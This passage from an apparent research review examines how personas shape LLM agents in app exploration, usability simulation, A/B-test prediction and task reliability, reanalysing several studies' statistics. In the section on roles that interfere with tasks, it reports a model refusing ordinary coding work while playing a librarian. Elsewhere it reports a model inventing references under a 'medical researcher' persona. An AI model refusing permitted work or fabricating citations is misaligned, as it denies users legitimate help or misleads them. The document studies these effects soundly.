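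The questionnaire scores also partly reflect what the program wrote into the profiles. One evolved persona, a former electrician called Elias, rates the threat he sees in advanced AI at 0.91, and one axis of the questionnaire for that setting measures this same view. A model that reads the number can easily pick matching answers. Profiles from a fixed collection can't contain such hints, because nobody wrote them with the questionnaire in mind. How models describe themselves is also only weakly linked to what they do, so a set of personas that covers 82% of the answers could cover much less of an app.

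The search did change the profiles in ways that may help agents act differently. Most of the best versions replaced childhood memories with explicit beliefs and rules of thumb for everyday decisions. The version with the largest volume wrote personas as lists of conditional rules, such as what a journalist does on receiving an anonymous tip. Such a rule gives an agent more to act on than one Concordia persona's memory of playing golf at age eight.

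Adapting the method to exploration would mean replacing the questionnaire with runs in an app and scoring the set of personas by the screens and functions it reached as a whole. Each evaluation would take far longer than answering multiple-choice questions. Paglieri and colleagues used questionnaires as a stand-in because variety in open-ended behaviour is hard to measure, but measuring it is less difficult in an app, where a program can count screens.

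### Personas revised after watching them behave

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) comes closer to scoring behaviour. It studies simulated users who chat with an assistant, for example to return a pair of shoes. By default, these users are polite and give every detail at once, so an assistant that does well with them may fail with real customers. The researchers add a "persona policy" to the simulated user's prompt, which changes how users communicate but not what they want.

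Their generator also decides how the personas will differ before it writes them. It starts with four behavioural axes that can each be on or off: terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. A model reads the task and the list of axes, then proposes all the personas together, each with a short summary and a setting for every axis. Four axes give 16 possible combinations, and a model that chooses ten of them together can avoid repeats. Separate calls then expand each combination into detailed instructions.

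Next, every simulated user has a full conversation with the assistant. A program describes the user's side of it with 19 numbers, including words per message, how often the user objects, and how many of the necessary details come in the first message. The coverage score compares these descriptions with those of real users' conversations:

error = (average distance from each human conversation to the nearest persona conversation) + (average distance from each persona conversation to the nearest human conversation),

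coverage = max(0, 1 − error / 2d),

where d is the average distance between two human conversations. The first part of the error grows when the personas miss something that people do, and the second grows when they do something that people don't. However, the first part is an average over real conversations. If 2% of customers behave in some unusual way, missing them affects only 2% of that average. Despite its name, this score is therefore partly a measure of population matching. In *Persona Generators*, by contrast, an empty corner of the space counts the same however few people belong there.

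The generator's code then goes through up to 70 rounds of revision. In each round, a model reads excerpts from the most and least human-like conversations and writes a short critique. Another model uses the critique and the scores to edit the axes, the prompts and the sampling rules. The table shows the resulting coverage on three of the benchmarks.

| Simulated users | Retail service | Programming help | General chat |
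|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.046 | 0.574 | 0.002 |
| Ten personas from one prompt | 0.100 | 0.347 | 0.000 |
| Generator before revision | 0.017 | 0.418 | 0.005 |
| Generator after revision | 0.602 | 0.609 | 0.533 |
| Real users | 0.614 | 0.694 | 0.700 |

Nearly all of the gain came from revising the generator in response to actual conversations. Before revision, the generator did worse than a single prompt on retail tasks, even though it chose the combinations together and both methods produced ten personas.

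The comparisons with default and real users are less fair. On the retail tasks, the default user had one conversation per task while each persona set had ten, and the figure for real users comes from groups of three. Ten real customers would probably cover more behaviours than three, so the gap between the revised personas and real users may be larger than the difference between 0.602 and 0.614.

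Revision turned general traits into specific instructions. Successful versions had axes such as "information velocity", and their personas included instructions for the simulated user to leave the order number out of the first message or to answer only one question at a time. The search did not need to start with difficult users. It reached a coverage of 0.70 when the initial axes were politeness, openness, trust and patience, compared with 0.62 in a matching run that started from contrasting traits.

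The added variety also seems useful. The researchers trained one assistant on default conversations and another on the same amount of data from a mixture that included the personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the assistant trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of the tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other.

This is better evidence about behaviour than a questionnaire, because each message changes what the assistant does next. But the personas varied how users talk, for example by withholding an order number, and an agent that explores an app alone has nobody to talk to. The feedback is the part most worth copying, since a tester could revise a persona generator after seeing which screens its agents missed.

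### More detail in each profile

*DEEPPERSONA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve personas by making each one longer. It extracts a tree of 8,496 human attributes from conversations between people and chatbots. To build a profile, the system first sets a core that includes age, location, career and values, taking some of these from tables to avoid the model's usual defaults. It then adds attributes from the tree, of which half are closely related to the core, 30% moderately related and 20% distant. A model fills in each value to fit the profile so far. A finished profile has about 200 attributes.

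When a model used DeepPersona's profiles to give personal advice, most quality scores peaked at 200 to 250 attributes per profile and fell at 300. Another test compared simulated answers to the World Values Survey with real answers from six countries. On most measures, DeepPersona's answers were closer to the real ones than those of two other methods. But this test measures how well a set of personas matches a population, so a set could do well without including any unusual people.

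The procedure also builds each profile separately, so no step makes a persona more different from the others. Detail may not help a model stay in character either. *MemoryForge* (2026), which presents a rival method, tested six kinds of persona in role-play with GPT-5.4-mini. DeepPersona had the lowest average score (3.98), slightly below a plain profile card (4.14). Neither project measured whether longer profiles lead agents to explore different parts of an environment.

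### Rewarding a new route

All of these methods use personas written before the agents start exploring. An alternative is to keep a record of earlier runs and direct the next one elsewhere. Ariyurek and colleagues did this in 2021 with Alternative Path Finder, a method for game-playing agents that learn from rewards. Without it, these agents tend to repeat one route.

The method fits a statistical model to the images from earlier runs. This model gives each new image a probability p, which is high if the image resembles the recorded ones. Let p_min be the lowest probability of any recorded image. During training, the new agent receives an extra reward at each step:

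- β − β / (1 + log(p_min / p)) if p ≤ p_min
- β / (1 + log(p / p_min)) − β if p > p_min

An image's bonus ranges from −β if it is very familiar to β if it is very unfamiliar. With β at 0.01 and natural logarithms, an image 2.7 times less probable than p_min receives a bonus of 0.005. The total bonus has a limit because the agent might otherwise keep visiting new places forever and neglect its goal.

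Ariyurek and colleagues tried this on a small map with five exits. The persona's only goal was to leave, and without the record it always took one of the two shortest routes. One of these had a total reward of 0.86, while a slightly longer route had 0.84. Adding the short route to the record lowered that route's reward to 0.76 and raised the longer route's to 0.98. Repeating the process with each new route produced six routes in all, without changing the persona. In a second experiment, in the game *Doom*, the method led the agent to take a 77-step route instead of a 52-step one.

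Whether the method counts a route as new depends on how it compares images. On the small map, it treated two routes to different exits as alike because they crossed the same area, but treated two routes to the same exit as different. A designer who wants to test every exit might have preferred to group routes by exit.

Another experiment suggests that personas and exploration can support each other. The Monster Killer, the Treasure Collector and the Completionist, which is rewarded for both killing monsters and collecting treasure, each killed one monster, took one treasure and left by the same door. Ariyurek and colleagues then added a bonus for rarely seen images, without using any record of other agents' routes. With the bonus, the Monster Killer killed two monsters and took no treasure, the Treasure Collector took three treasures and killed nothing, and the Completionist did both. The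 agents had different goals from the start, but had not explored enough for their behaviour to differ.

### Barring what earlier runs reached

A program can put such a record in a language-model agent's prompt, so the agent doesn't need retraining to use it. *PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) used this method to create browsing histories for a benchmark of personalised web agents. Each invented user has fixed preferences, such as mystery novels on a library site, and needs five to eight sessions that reflect the same preference but end at different items. To stop the agent from returning to a few popular items, the program adds the item reached in each session to a list, then includes the list in the next prompt with an instruction to find something else.

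Before the sessions, an agent explores each site in rounds to find out what kinds of request it supports. Each round starts with a record of the requests and web addresses from earlier rounds, and the agent must base its next request on a different kind of preference.

The second record is probably more useful for testing. Opening a second mystery novel usually takes the same clicks as opening the first, but a new kind of request may lead to a filter or menu that no earlier run used. Yang and colleagues did not run either step without its record, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

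### What a record can add to a persona

A persona doesn't tell an agent what other runs have found. Suppose that an app has ten functions and each run tries one. Even if a perfect set of personas made every function equally likely, ten independent runs would find only

10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5

functions on average, because some runs would repeat others. With a complete record and an agent that always obeys it, ten runs would find all ten. Ten personas could do equally well if each had a different function to try, but the tester would need to know the functions in advance.

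In practice the advantage is smaller, because agents don't always use the record, as DroidAgent's repeated tasks showed. A record also gives an agent no reason to return to a form already on the list, even though a persona that types very long text might break it. A record therefore seems better suited to reaching new places, and a persona to trying new things in places the agent has already visited.

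Testing this would take four groups of runs with the same agent, goal and time limit: one with varied personas, one with a record, one with both and one with neither. The security-testing agents in *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) would suit the record comparison because they can run with or without notes on what they have already examined, although those notes last for only one run. If union coverage were 50% with neither, 60% with personas and 75% with a record, then 76% with both would mean that personas add almost nothing once there is a record. A result of 85% would mean that each adds coverage that the other does not.

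A fifth group should receive an instruction to try something unusual, but no record. Without this group, the tester couldn't tell whether a gain seen with the record came from the information about earlier runs or from the request for novelty. The tester would also have to repeat each whole group several times, because runs that share a record depend on one another. A sequence of nine such runs counts as one observation of the method.

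## Do persona-driven agents explore as real users do?

PersonaTester's nine agents would be useful for finding faults even if no customer behaved like any of them. Usability researchers, however, want to learn where people hesitate, go wrong or give up, and they usually find out by watching a few people use the product. Agents can stand in for those people only if the agents differ from one another much as people do.

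Suppose five people open 2, 4, 6, 12 and 26 screens of the flashcard app, and five agents open 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11. The agents match people's average of 10 screens but not the spread, because no agent stops after two screens or continues to 26. All five agents might still notice that the "Save" button looks disabled, so they could be good at finding faults even if they don't otherwise behave like people. Researchers have tested simulated users on average behaviour, spread and fault-finding, with very different results.

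### Sixty shoppers looking for a jacket

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UXAGENT*, present a system that simulates the participants in a usability test of a website. (They are not the group that studied the default assistant.) The system works in these steps:

1. The researcher supplies one example persona and a demographic distribution, such as the share of users with a low income.
2. The program draws characteristics from the distribution, and a model writes a full persona around them. Each prompt includes a randomly chosen earlier persona as an example, so that the new ones don't all copy the first.
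3. Each agent receives an intent. In the test it was the same for everyone: "buy a jacket".
4. The agent browses until it buys something or closes the browser.
5. The researcher can watch a replay, read the agent's reasoning, and interview it in a chat that includes its persona and a record of its session.

A longer paper on the system, also called *UXAGENT* (2025), explains how the agent browses. A fast loop reads the page, plans a step and acts. A slow loop runs alongside it, reflecting on what has happened and producing stray thoughts in imitation of a wandering mind. The loops share a memory, from which the program retrieves the entries with the highest scores:

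score = (w₁ × importance + w₂ × relevance + w₃ × recency) × w_type.

Importance measures how closely a memory fits the original intent, relevance measures how closely it fits the current situation, and recency decays exponentially with time. The agent may therefore retrieve a stray thought about dinner right after having it, but it soon retrieves memories about jackets instead. The researchers did not test whether the stray thoughts changed what any agent did.

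Lu and colleagues ran 60 agents in WebArena's shop, divided evenly among three genders and five income brackets. The agents took 9.26 steps on average, and 45 of them bought something. Average spending, from the lowest income bracket to the highest, was $28, $16, $55, $41 and $75. Lu and colleagues say that spending rises with income, which is true overall, although it fell between the first and second brackets and between the third and fourth. With only 12 agents per bracket, a few expensive purchases could produce much of the pattern. The study had no human shoppers to compare the agents with.

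Five researchers with one to six years of user-experience (UX) work then analysed the sessions as if they were running the study. On a five-point scale, they rated the data 3.0 for realism, 3.4 for helpfulness and 3.6 for trustworthiness, and the interviews with agents 4.8 for helpfulness. The high score for interviews is a little worrying because models' descriptions of themselves only weakly predict their behaviour.

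The researchers doubted the recorded thoughts, which were far too detailed for a person skimming a page, and worried that the model was reproducing stereotypes, for example that women buy more than men. Non-binary agents did buy less often than the others. One researcher suspected the shop had too few unisex products, and found an agent that had searched for a unisex jacket, opened a women's one and left. Lu and colleagues say this proved the hypothesis, but one session can't rule out that the model was reproducing a stereotype. The same researcher tried to find out why most agents named Jake had made a purchase, even though the names were random.

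### Why agents don't get lost

Lu and colleagues write that human shoppers often follow a "twisted shopping path" with many seemingly wasted actions, whereas developers optimise web agents to finish in as few steps as possible. A short path is good for an assistant, but the seemingly wasted actions are much of what a researcher wants to see in a usability test.

In *Towards Realistic Artificial User-Guided Usability Test Executions Using GenAI*, Arends, Winkelmann and colleagues describe their system, vizron, which adds a persona to the prompt of Browser-Use, an existing tool for controlling a browser. The persona includes an age, an occupation, navigation preferences and examples of how the person talks while using a website. In several trial runs, the personas did not affect the routes the agents took. An agent acting as a senior citizen might comment on the small text and complicated layout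 but still go straight to the best option.

Arends and colleagues attribute this partly to conflicting instructions. The Browser-Use prompt pushes the model to be efficient, while the persona calls for a particular person's habits and limitations. But even a neutral prompt might not solve the problem. Small text is no harder for a model to process than large text when it also receives the page's underlying code, and the model doesn't get bored or interrupted. The agent therefore has to deliberately act out the effects of any impatience or poor eyesight its persona describes.

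*Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) directly compares a language model with people on cognitive walkthroughs, in which an evaluator goes through a task step by step and looks for places where a user might not know what to do. The model completed more tasks than the human participants and took better routes, but it reported fewer navigation problems. A designer who relied on the model would have thought the apps easier to navigate than people found them.

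As a remedy, Arends and colleagues propose separating the persona from the execution. In the planned version of vizron, one part of the system will take on the persona, decide what to do next, and describe it in a comment. Browser-Use will only work out how to carry out that action. Arends and colleagues also want to give each simulated user a changing "mental model", including what the user already knows about the app and expects it to do.

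They had not yet tested this design. It should remove the conflict between the two prompts and would let a persona decide to give up or read the help page. It may still not reproduce other human errors. If the persona decides to open the menu, Browser-Use will find the menu button even if it is an icon that most older users would overlook. Training may also still bias the model playing the persona toward sensible next steps.

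Making an agent less capable does not make it behave more like a person. In *SimGym*, Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues (2026) built simulated shoppers for the e-commerce company Shopify and tried removing their memory of the current session. The share of agents that reached their goal fell from 90% to 45%, and many got stuck repeating actions they had already tried. People get lost too, but usually for reasons other than forgetting the last page they saw. Without memory, the agents also became much worse at predicting how real customers would respond to a redesign.

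### Finding faults on a flawed site

In *UXCascade*, Holter, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated users can help professionals find faults. They built an online T-shirt shop with 17 planted problems. For example, sorting prices from low to high put the highest first, and the "Add to cart" button looked disabled. They gave the simulated shoppers four traits with two values each, such as rushed or not rushed, and used two agents for each of the 16 combinations. The UXCascade tool groups the problems the agents report by goal and trait and links each one to the agent's reasoning.

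Eight UX professionals first examined the shop for seven minutes without help. They then had ten minutes with UXCascade and ten minutes with a list of problems reported by ten human users. Half used UXCascade first.

| Phase | Planted problems found per person |
|---|---|
| Without help | 3.6 |
| With UXCascade | 2.9 |
| With the human reports | 2.6 |

Across all eight people, one kind of help led to 23 finds and the other to 21, so neither was clearly better. Holter and colleagues conclude that the tool performs about as well as human feedback. But the professionals could still look at the shop themselves in every phase, and nobody spent the extra time without help, so some of those finds might have come simply from looking for longer.

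Several participants doubted that the agents behaved like real users. One said the simulations lacked reactions like the human comment "this promo code feels like a scam". Yet several also accepted UXCascade's findings at face value while double-checking the human reports, perhaps because the tool presented them more neatly.

Touir, Ktata and Soui, in *Grounding Persona-Driven Usability Simulation in Established Standards*, measured the accuracy of the agents' reports more directly. Three experts independently labelled the usability problems in each of 45 prototypes. When one agent worked alone, 75% of the problems it reported under one usability standard matched an expert's label. In the full system, a supervising agent checked each report against the session record, and the figure rose to 91%. The full system found about the same share of the experts' problems as the single agent did.

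The supervisor also looked for contradictions like the one in vizron, where an agent acknowledges a limitation and then ignores it. Such contradictions fell from 45% to 0.8%. The supervisor can discard a doubtful report or rerun part of a session, so the improvement doesn't mean the underlying agents became better at staying in character. Touir and colleagues did not test agents without personas.

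Simulated users can therefore help find faults, at least as a first check. But neither experiment shows that personas are why they help, and neither required the agents to move through a site as people do.

### A million customers and 500 agents

The largest comparison with human sessions comes from Lu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENT A/B*, some of whom also worked on UXAgent. An A/B test shows two versions of a page to different groups of customers and compares what they do. Amazon was testing a shorter list of search filters on about two million customers, and the researchers simulated the same test with 1,000 persona agents. These are the averages per session for the existing design:

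| | 1 million customers | 500 agents |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 15.96 | 6.05 |
| Searches | 6.40 | 1.42 |
| Products opened | 6.96 | 1.87 |
| Filters chosen | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Purchases | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The agents opened about a quarter as many products as the customers did and made less than a quarter as many searches, but their purchase rate was about 30% higher. Lu and colleagues nevertheless call the purchase rates comparable. They say the task conditions were identical, but the agents were assigned shopping intentions, while the customers presumably came for their own reasons, including just to look around. Part of the gap may come from the goal rather than the persona. Because the experiment had no group of agents without personas, it can't show whether personas made the sessions more or less like human ones.

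The main result is also weaker than it looks. With the shorter filter list, 414 of 500 agents bought something, compared with 403 of 500 with the existing list. Lu and colleagues report a significant difference (χ² = 5.51), but an ordinary chi-squared test on those counts gives

χ² = 1000 × (403 × 86 − 97 × 414)² / (500 × 500 × 817 × 183) ≈ 0.81,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.37. They also report that the human test pointed in the same direction. In a single test, the directions would agree half of the time by chance.

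### Predicting the response to a redesign

Shopify's SimGym has been tested on many more redesigns, and its researchers also tested it without personas. It builds personas from the browsing sessions of a shop's real visitors. A program sorts the sessions into five clusters, and a model turns typical sessions from each cluster into profiles. Each profile includes scores for price sensitivity and for interest in luxury, performance and ethics. It also includes a score for "exploration depth", based on how long people stayed, how often they searched and how many products they viewed. Each agent also receives a shopping intent.

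Castelo and colleagues tested the system on 20 shops that had changed their visual design. A later paper also called *SimGym*, by Li, Malik and colleagues (2026; not the WebRider group), used 50 shops and agents that could see screenshots. Both teams ran 600 agents per shop and checked whether the share that added a product to the cart changed in the same direction as it had among real customers. They also calculated the correlation between the simulated and real changes.

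| What the agents received | Right direction, 20 shops | Correlation | Right direction, 50 shops | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and persona from the shop's own visitors | 69% | 0.64 | 77% | 0.55 |
| Intent and persona from similar shops' visitors | 62% | 0.27 | – | – |
| Intent only | 52% | 0.27 | 44% | 0.02 |
| Product to look for only | – | – | 51% | −0.14 |

This is the best evidence that personas can make a group of agents more like a group of people. Agents without personas predicted the right direction for about half of the shops, which is about as well as guessing would do. In the larger study, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy was 66% to 87% with personas and 32% to 56% with only an intent, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with personas, the simulation was wrong for about one redesign in four.

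It is less certain that a shop's own personas work better than borrowed ones, since the gap between 69% and 62% of 20 shops is little more than one shop. Personas also helped agents finish in the smaller study, where 17% of agents with only an intent ran out of steps, compared with about 10% of those with personas from the shop's own visitors. This differs from vizron's experience, perhaps because a score for exploration depth is more useful to an agent deciding how to browse than an age or occupation is.

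However, agents don't need to browse realistically to predict a change in the average. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar and Perelli (2026) gave models personas based on real customers' behaviour and had them answer structured questions about the two designs in each A/B test. The models predicted the direction of 40 tests with 75% to 80% accuracy, about the same as SimGym's browsing agents achieved on different tests.

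### Predicting one person's next action

Another way to test realism is to show a model the beginning of a real session and have it predict the next action. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) did this with 31,865 online shopping sessions containing 230,965 actions. Models given only a prompt were right 11.86% of the time, while a small model trained on real sessions was right 17.26% of the time.

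Those sessions averaged about seven actions, less than half the figure for Amazon customers in the A/B test. Agents that take six actions would be close to the average for this second group of shoppers. The two studies probably counted different things as actions or selected different sessions, so session lengths are comparable only within a study.

The low accuracy is not quite as damning as it seems, because people in the same situation do different things and nobody can predict them all. Accuracy can even favour the less realistic of two simulators. Suppose that on some page 60% of people open a product and 40% go back. A simulator that always opens a product is right 60% of the time but has no variety at all. One that opens a product in 60% of runs and goes back in 40% reproduces the human spread exactly, but it is right only

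0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

of the time. A researcher who selects models by next-action accuracy may therefore end up with agents that all do the most common thing.

### The spread across users

There is much less evidence about the spread than about averages. The A/B study on Amazon gives only means, so it can't show whether some agents browsed as long as the most persistent customers. Castelo and colleagues report that SimGym's agents took 11.7 steps on average, with a wide standard deviation of 9.2, but about a tenth of the agents reached the step limit, which must have added to the spread. They give no matching figure for human sessions or for agents without personas.

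SimGym's method also loses some human variety when it builds profiles. For each cluster, it uses the sessions closest to the centre because they are the most representative. If visitors in a cluster viewed between 3 and 40 products, with an average of 10, most profiles will describe people who viewed about 10. This is reasonable for predicting an average, but it leaves out the unusual visitors, who are the most likely to reach rarely used parts of a site.

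The direct comparisons suggest that agents vary less than people do. In a pilot study for UXCascade, Holter and colleagues found that agents varied significantly less than human users in their clicks and in the page elements they explored, even though the agents had personas and a setting that encourages varied output. They give no figures for the difference. They think that a few traits are not enough to describe a person and that agents need richer profiles. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a study of how websites can recognise agents, found that human visits had the most varied combinations of events, such as scrolls and pointer movements, and that agents often fell between people and scripted bots.

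No study of browsing has yet shown that a group of persona agents matches the spread of real users' behavior. The persona policies in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* came closer, but they did so in conversations with an assistant, and only after many rounds of comparison with real conversations.

A proper test would record perhaps 100 people doing a task on a site, then run 100 agents with personas and 100 without on the same task. It would compare how much session length varied within each of the three groups, which pages each group reached, and how many of its members reached each page.

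Even a matching spread would not be enough for some purposes, because agents with a given persona also have to behave like the people they represent. If older people struggle with a form but only the agents with young personas do, the spread could match while the advice to the designer would be wrong. The method in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) could reveal this kind of error. It pairs each agent with one human participant who used Amazon's shopping assistant, then compares their purchases, messages and survey answers.

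### Simulated users for early drafts

Most of these researchers don't propose to replace human participants. Lu and colleagues intended UXAgent for pilot sessions, in which a researcher looks for flaws in a study before taking up real participants' time. In the A/B study, the agents are meant to try out designs before Amazon shows them to customers. Touir and colleagues call their system a first-pass filter, and Arends and colleagues recommend a final test with people.

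The case for this use is strong because the alternative is often no test at all. Before building UXCascade, Holter and colleagues interviewed five UX professionals, one of whom estimated that a design goes through 10 to 20 versions or more. Few teams can recruit new participants for every version. Another interviewee said, "I don't think the AI could ever replace a human study", but welcomed simulations as one more source of information. It hardly matters whether an agent browses like a person if it finds a broken filter or a missing confirmation message.

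The argument is weaker when a team wants to know how a particular group will cope. Lu and colleagues suggest that persona agents could help test designs for older adults and people with little digital experience, who are hard to recruit. But these are the users a fluent agent is least likely to resemble, as vizron's senior citizen showed. If such an agent gets through a form easily, the team learns little about whether an older person would, and may feel less need to find an older person and ask.

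## What does a persona cost in task success and reliability?

A persona can make an agent less reliable in ways unrelated to the person it describes, for example by leading it to break a formatting rule. In the investigation games that compared personas with stories, success rates ranged from 0% for some personas to 100% for others. That range doesn't show whether the agents would have done better without a persona, which researchers can only learn by running the same task with and without one.

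### The same request with and without a role

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, built such a comparison from real chats in which users had given a chatbot a role and a task. They prepared and scored each pair in four steps:

1. They wrote two versions of the request, one with the role and one without, and kept everything else the same. They discarded tasks that depended on the role.
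2. They added the same one to three rules to both versions, such as "use no commas" or "answer in exactly eight sentences". A program can check whether an answer follows them.
3. A model played the user and continued each conversation for up to five turns.
4. The same model judged both sets of answers against one checklist, which it wrote from the version without the role.

Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, so a difficult request affects both. The first answers are the most directly comparable, because the conversations diverge afterwards. The simulated user's prompt included the persona in both conditions, so its later questions may have hinted at the role even when the model answering them had no persona.

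These are the results for four of the eight models, without and then with a persona:

| Model | Expert depth (1–5) | Procedure (1–5) | Followed every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 → 3.83 | 3.89 → 4.40 | 78.4% → 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 → 3.25 | 4.05 → 3.82 | 74.9% → 58.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 → 3.80 | 4.16 → 4.35 | 89.4% → 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 → 4.20 | 3.78 → 4.58 | 84.5% → 55.6% |

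Ji and colleagues report that expert depth and procedure improved in all eight models except Claude, though Llama 3.3's gain in depth was only 0.05 and not significant. Rule-following fell in every model, by 17 to 30 percentage points.

With a persona, the models performed similarly, following every rule in 52% to 60% of cases. Personas interfered most with rules about the body of the answer, such as forbidden words or a word limit, and less with rules about titles and section labels. This difference may partly explain why the results were so close. In one example, a user asked for a search pattern to find salary information in German text and banned commas. Without a persona, the model gave only the pattern. With an "analyst" persona, it added an explanation with four commas and pointed out that the pattern had none.

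Answers with a persona were also longer, so they had more room for expertise, invented details and stray commas. Ji and colleagues therefore compared only pairs in which the persona answer was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the other, and also ran a regression that adjusts for length. For the Qwen models, the average gain in depth fell from 0.97 to 0.46 with matching and 0.36 with the regression. The gain in procedure fell from 0.69 to 0.23 and 0.21, respectively. Length therefore accounts for more than half of each gain, but not all of it.

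The odds of following a rule with a persona were about an eighth of the odds without one, whether or not the analysis adjusted for length, so length explains almost none of the drop.

The evidence on unsupported details is weaker. The judge looked for statistics, names, citations and similar specifics that the answer gave without support, but did not check whether they were false. Scores for avoiding them fell in six models, by at most 0.12 points, and rose slightly for GPT-5.4. For the Qwen models, the decline disappeared after adjusting for length, but it still matters to readers because the persona made the answers longer. One model refused to write a medical case study when it had no persona, but wrote one with invented references when given the persona of a "medical researcher".

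Expert depth does not guarantee accuracy either. When four models from different families judged the same 200 pairs, all four rated procedure higher with a persona, but two rated correctness lower. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) also reports that expert personas lowered scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and that the shortest persona lowered them least.

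### Roles that interfere with the task

A persona can also keep a model from attempting the task. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave two models 12 programming tasks and ran each task five times with each persona. One persona was Linnea, a research librarian whose description did not mention programming. Of Claude Opus 4.8's 60 answers with this persona, 55 included an objection that it was a librarian or not a programmer, and 12 contained no code.

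On average, Opus's answers passed 92% of tests without a persona but only 67% as Linnea. Twelve of its 60 answers as Linnea were refusals, which alone would have lowered the average to about 74%, so they explain most of the drop. GPT-5.5 never refused as Linnea, and its score fell only from 97% to 95%. Salomon and colleagues noticed the refusals after the experiment and had not set out to test for them. The difference in correctness between the two models is also not significant in an analysis that allows for the small number of tasks (p = 0.116).

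An agent exploring an app as someone with no technical background might avoid the developer settings. That would be in character, but it would lower coverage.

In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2026) tested personas that consisted of little more than a demographic label on five agent benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3's score in a card game fell from 71.2% to 45.0% when its persona was from Africa. The same persona raised its success rate on household tasks from 86% to 90%. None of the racial and regional personas changed any model's score in online shopping or database work by more than about three points.

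Cao and colleagues attribute the changes to stereotypes, but their persona runs also began with an exchange that the baseline lacked, in which the assistant accepted the role and offered to answer questions. All six racial and regional personas lowered the card-game scores of the other two models, so the exchange itself may have contributed to the drop. A control with the same exchange and a neutral role would have separated its effect from that of the stereotypes.

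*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details in the persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points.

Personas can also help an agent finish its task. In SimGym's 20-shop test, removing the persona lowered the share of shoppers that reached their goal from 90% to 79%. In *SimPersona* (2026), another shopping simulation, agents with a persona took 23% more actions per session but visited only 10% more pages (3.9 instead of 3.6).

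### Turning a persona into a strategy

In most of these experiments, the model interpreted its persona as it went along. In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) had models turn each persona into a fixed strategy before play began. They used PERIL, a game similar to the board game *Risk*, in which players place armies, attack neighbouring regions and try to occupy the whole map.

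Licato and colleagues chose 50 personas that differed in traits such as strategic thinking and willingness to take risks. Each player had weights between 0 and 100 for about 40 rules, such as attacking when it has at least twice as many units as the defender. During the game, a program used these weights to score the possible moves, then picked one at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely.

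In the direct method, the model read the persona and chose the weights itself. In the other method, it answered a questionnaire in character, with statements such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions." Each answer added up to two points to the rules that fitted it, and subtracted the same number from opposing rules. If r is a rule's points divided by the maximum it could have received, its weight for positive r was

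w = 0.5 × 95 × r + 5.

A rule with no points kept the default weight of 5, and a rule with the maximum got a weight of 52.5. When r is negative, the printed formula lowers the weight by at most 0.1. Unless the formula is misprinted, a persona's dislikes hardly affected its play.

With GPT-4o and the questionnaire, personas that another model rated as strategic thinkers tended to win more (correlations of 0.49 and 0.40 in two runs). With the direct method, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.05. A geopolitical strategist came first in one questionnaire run and a child laughing at a street performer came last, but a person afraid of throwing things away was also in the top five. The pattern was much weaker with Llama 3 8B, the smallest model.

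Licato and colleagues conclude that asking a model to act as a persona may not produce realistic and diverse decisions without a step like the questionnaire. However, the direct method did produce lasting differences between players. Their rankings in two runs correlated at 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the questionnaire players. These differences didn't match the traits the researchers had rated.

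The tournament also had no player without a persona, so it shows which personas beat the others but not whether any improved on the model's ordinary play.

A tester could use a similar questionnaire about testing habits to set an exploring program's priorities. People could inspect how the answers were turned into priorities, but fixed priorities can't adapt to what happens during the run, a limitation Licato and colleagues acknowledge in their own players.

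### Adding a trait to every choice

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Dynamics*, steered agents through text adventures without a persona prompt. Their agents learned from rewards to estimate a value Q for each possible action. A separate classifier labelled the action +1 if it expressed a trait strongly, −1 if it expressed the opposite, and 0 if it was neutral. The adjusted value was

Q′ = Q + γC,

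where C is the label and γ sets the strength of the trait. A negative γ steers the agent towards the opposite of the trait. Suppose "wait" has a value of 4.3 and is neutral, while "open window" has a value of 4.0 and counts as open to experience. With γ at 0.5, opening the window rises to 4.5 and becomes the better choice. A language model may disregard a trait in its prompt, but here the trait enters the calculation at every step.

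Across 15 games, agents steered towards high openness scored 6.5 on average, compared with 5.6 for agents without a trait and 4.4 for those steered towards low openness. In *Zork I*, which has 110 locations, the three groups visited an average of 10.2, 9.5 and 8.3 locations per episode, respectively. The differences were proportionally larger for locations far from the start, with averages of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.3.

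Something other than wider exploration must have contributed to the scores in *Zork I*. Agents steered towards high neuroticism reached as many distant places as those steered towards high openness but performed only half as many actions that earned points. Every steered agent also outscored the one without a trait, even the low-openness agent, which saw fewer places.

Openness includes curiosity and a taste for new experiences, so adding it to an agent's values is close to adding a bonus for exploration. As one would expect, this helps in adventure games. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar advantage for language models whose internal activity the researchers altered, with high openness beating low openness on seven of eight benchmarks. Neither result shows that writing "curious" in a prompt would have the same effect.

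### What an agent looks for and what it reports

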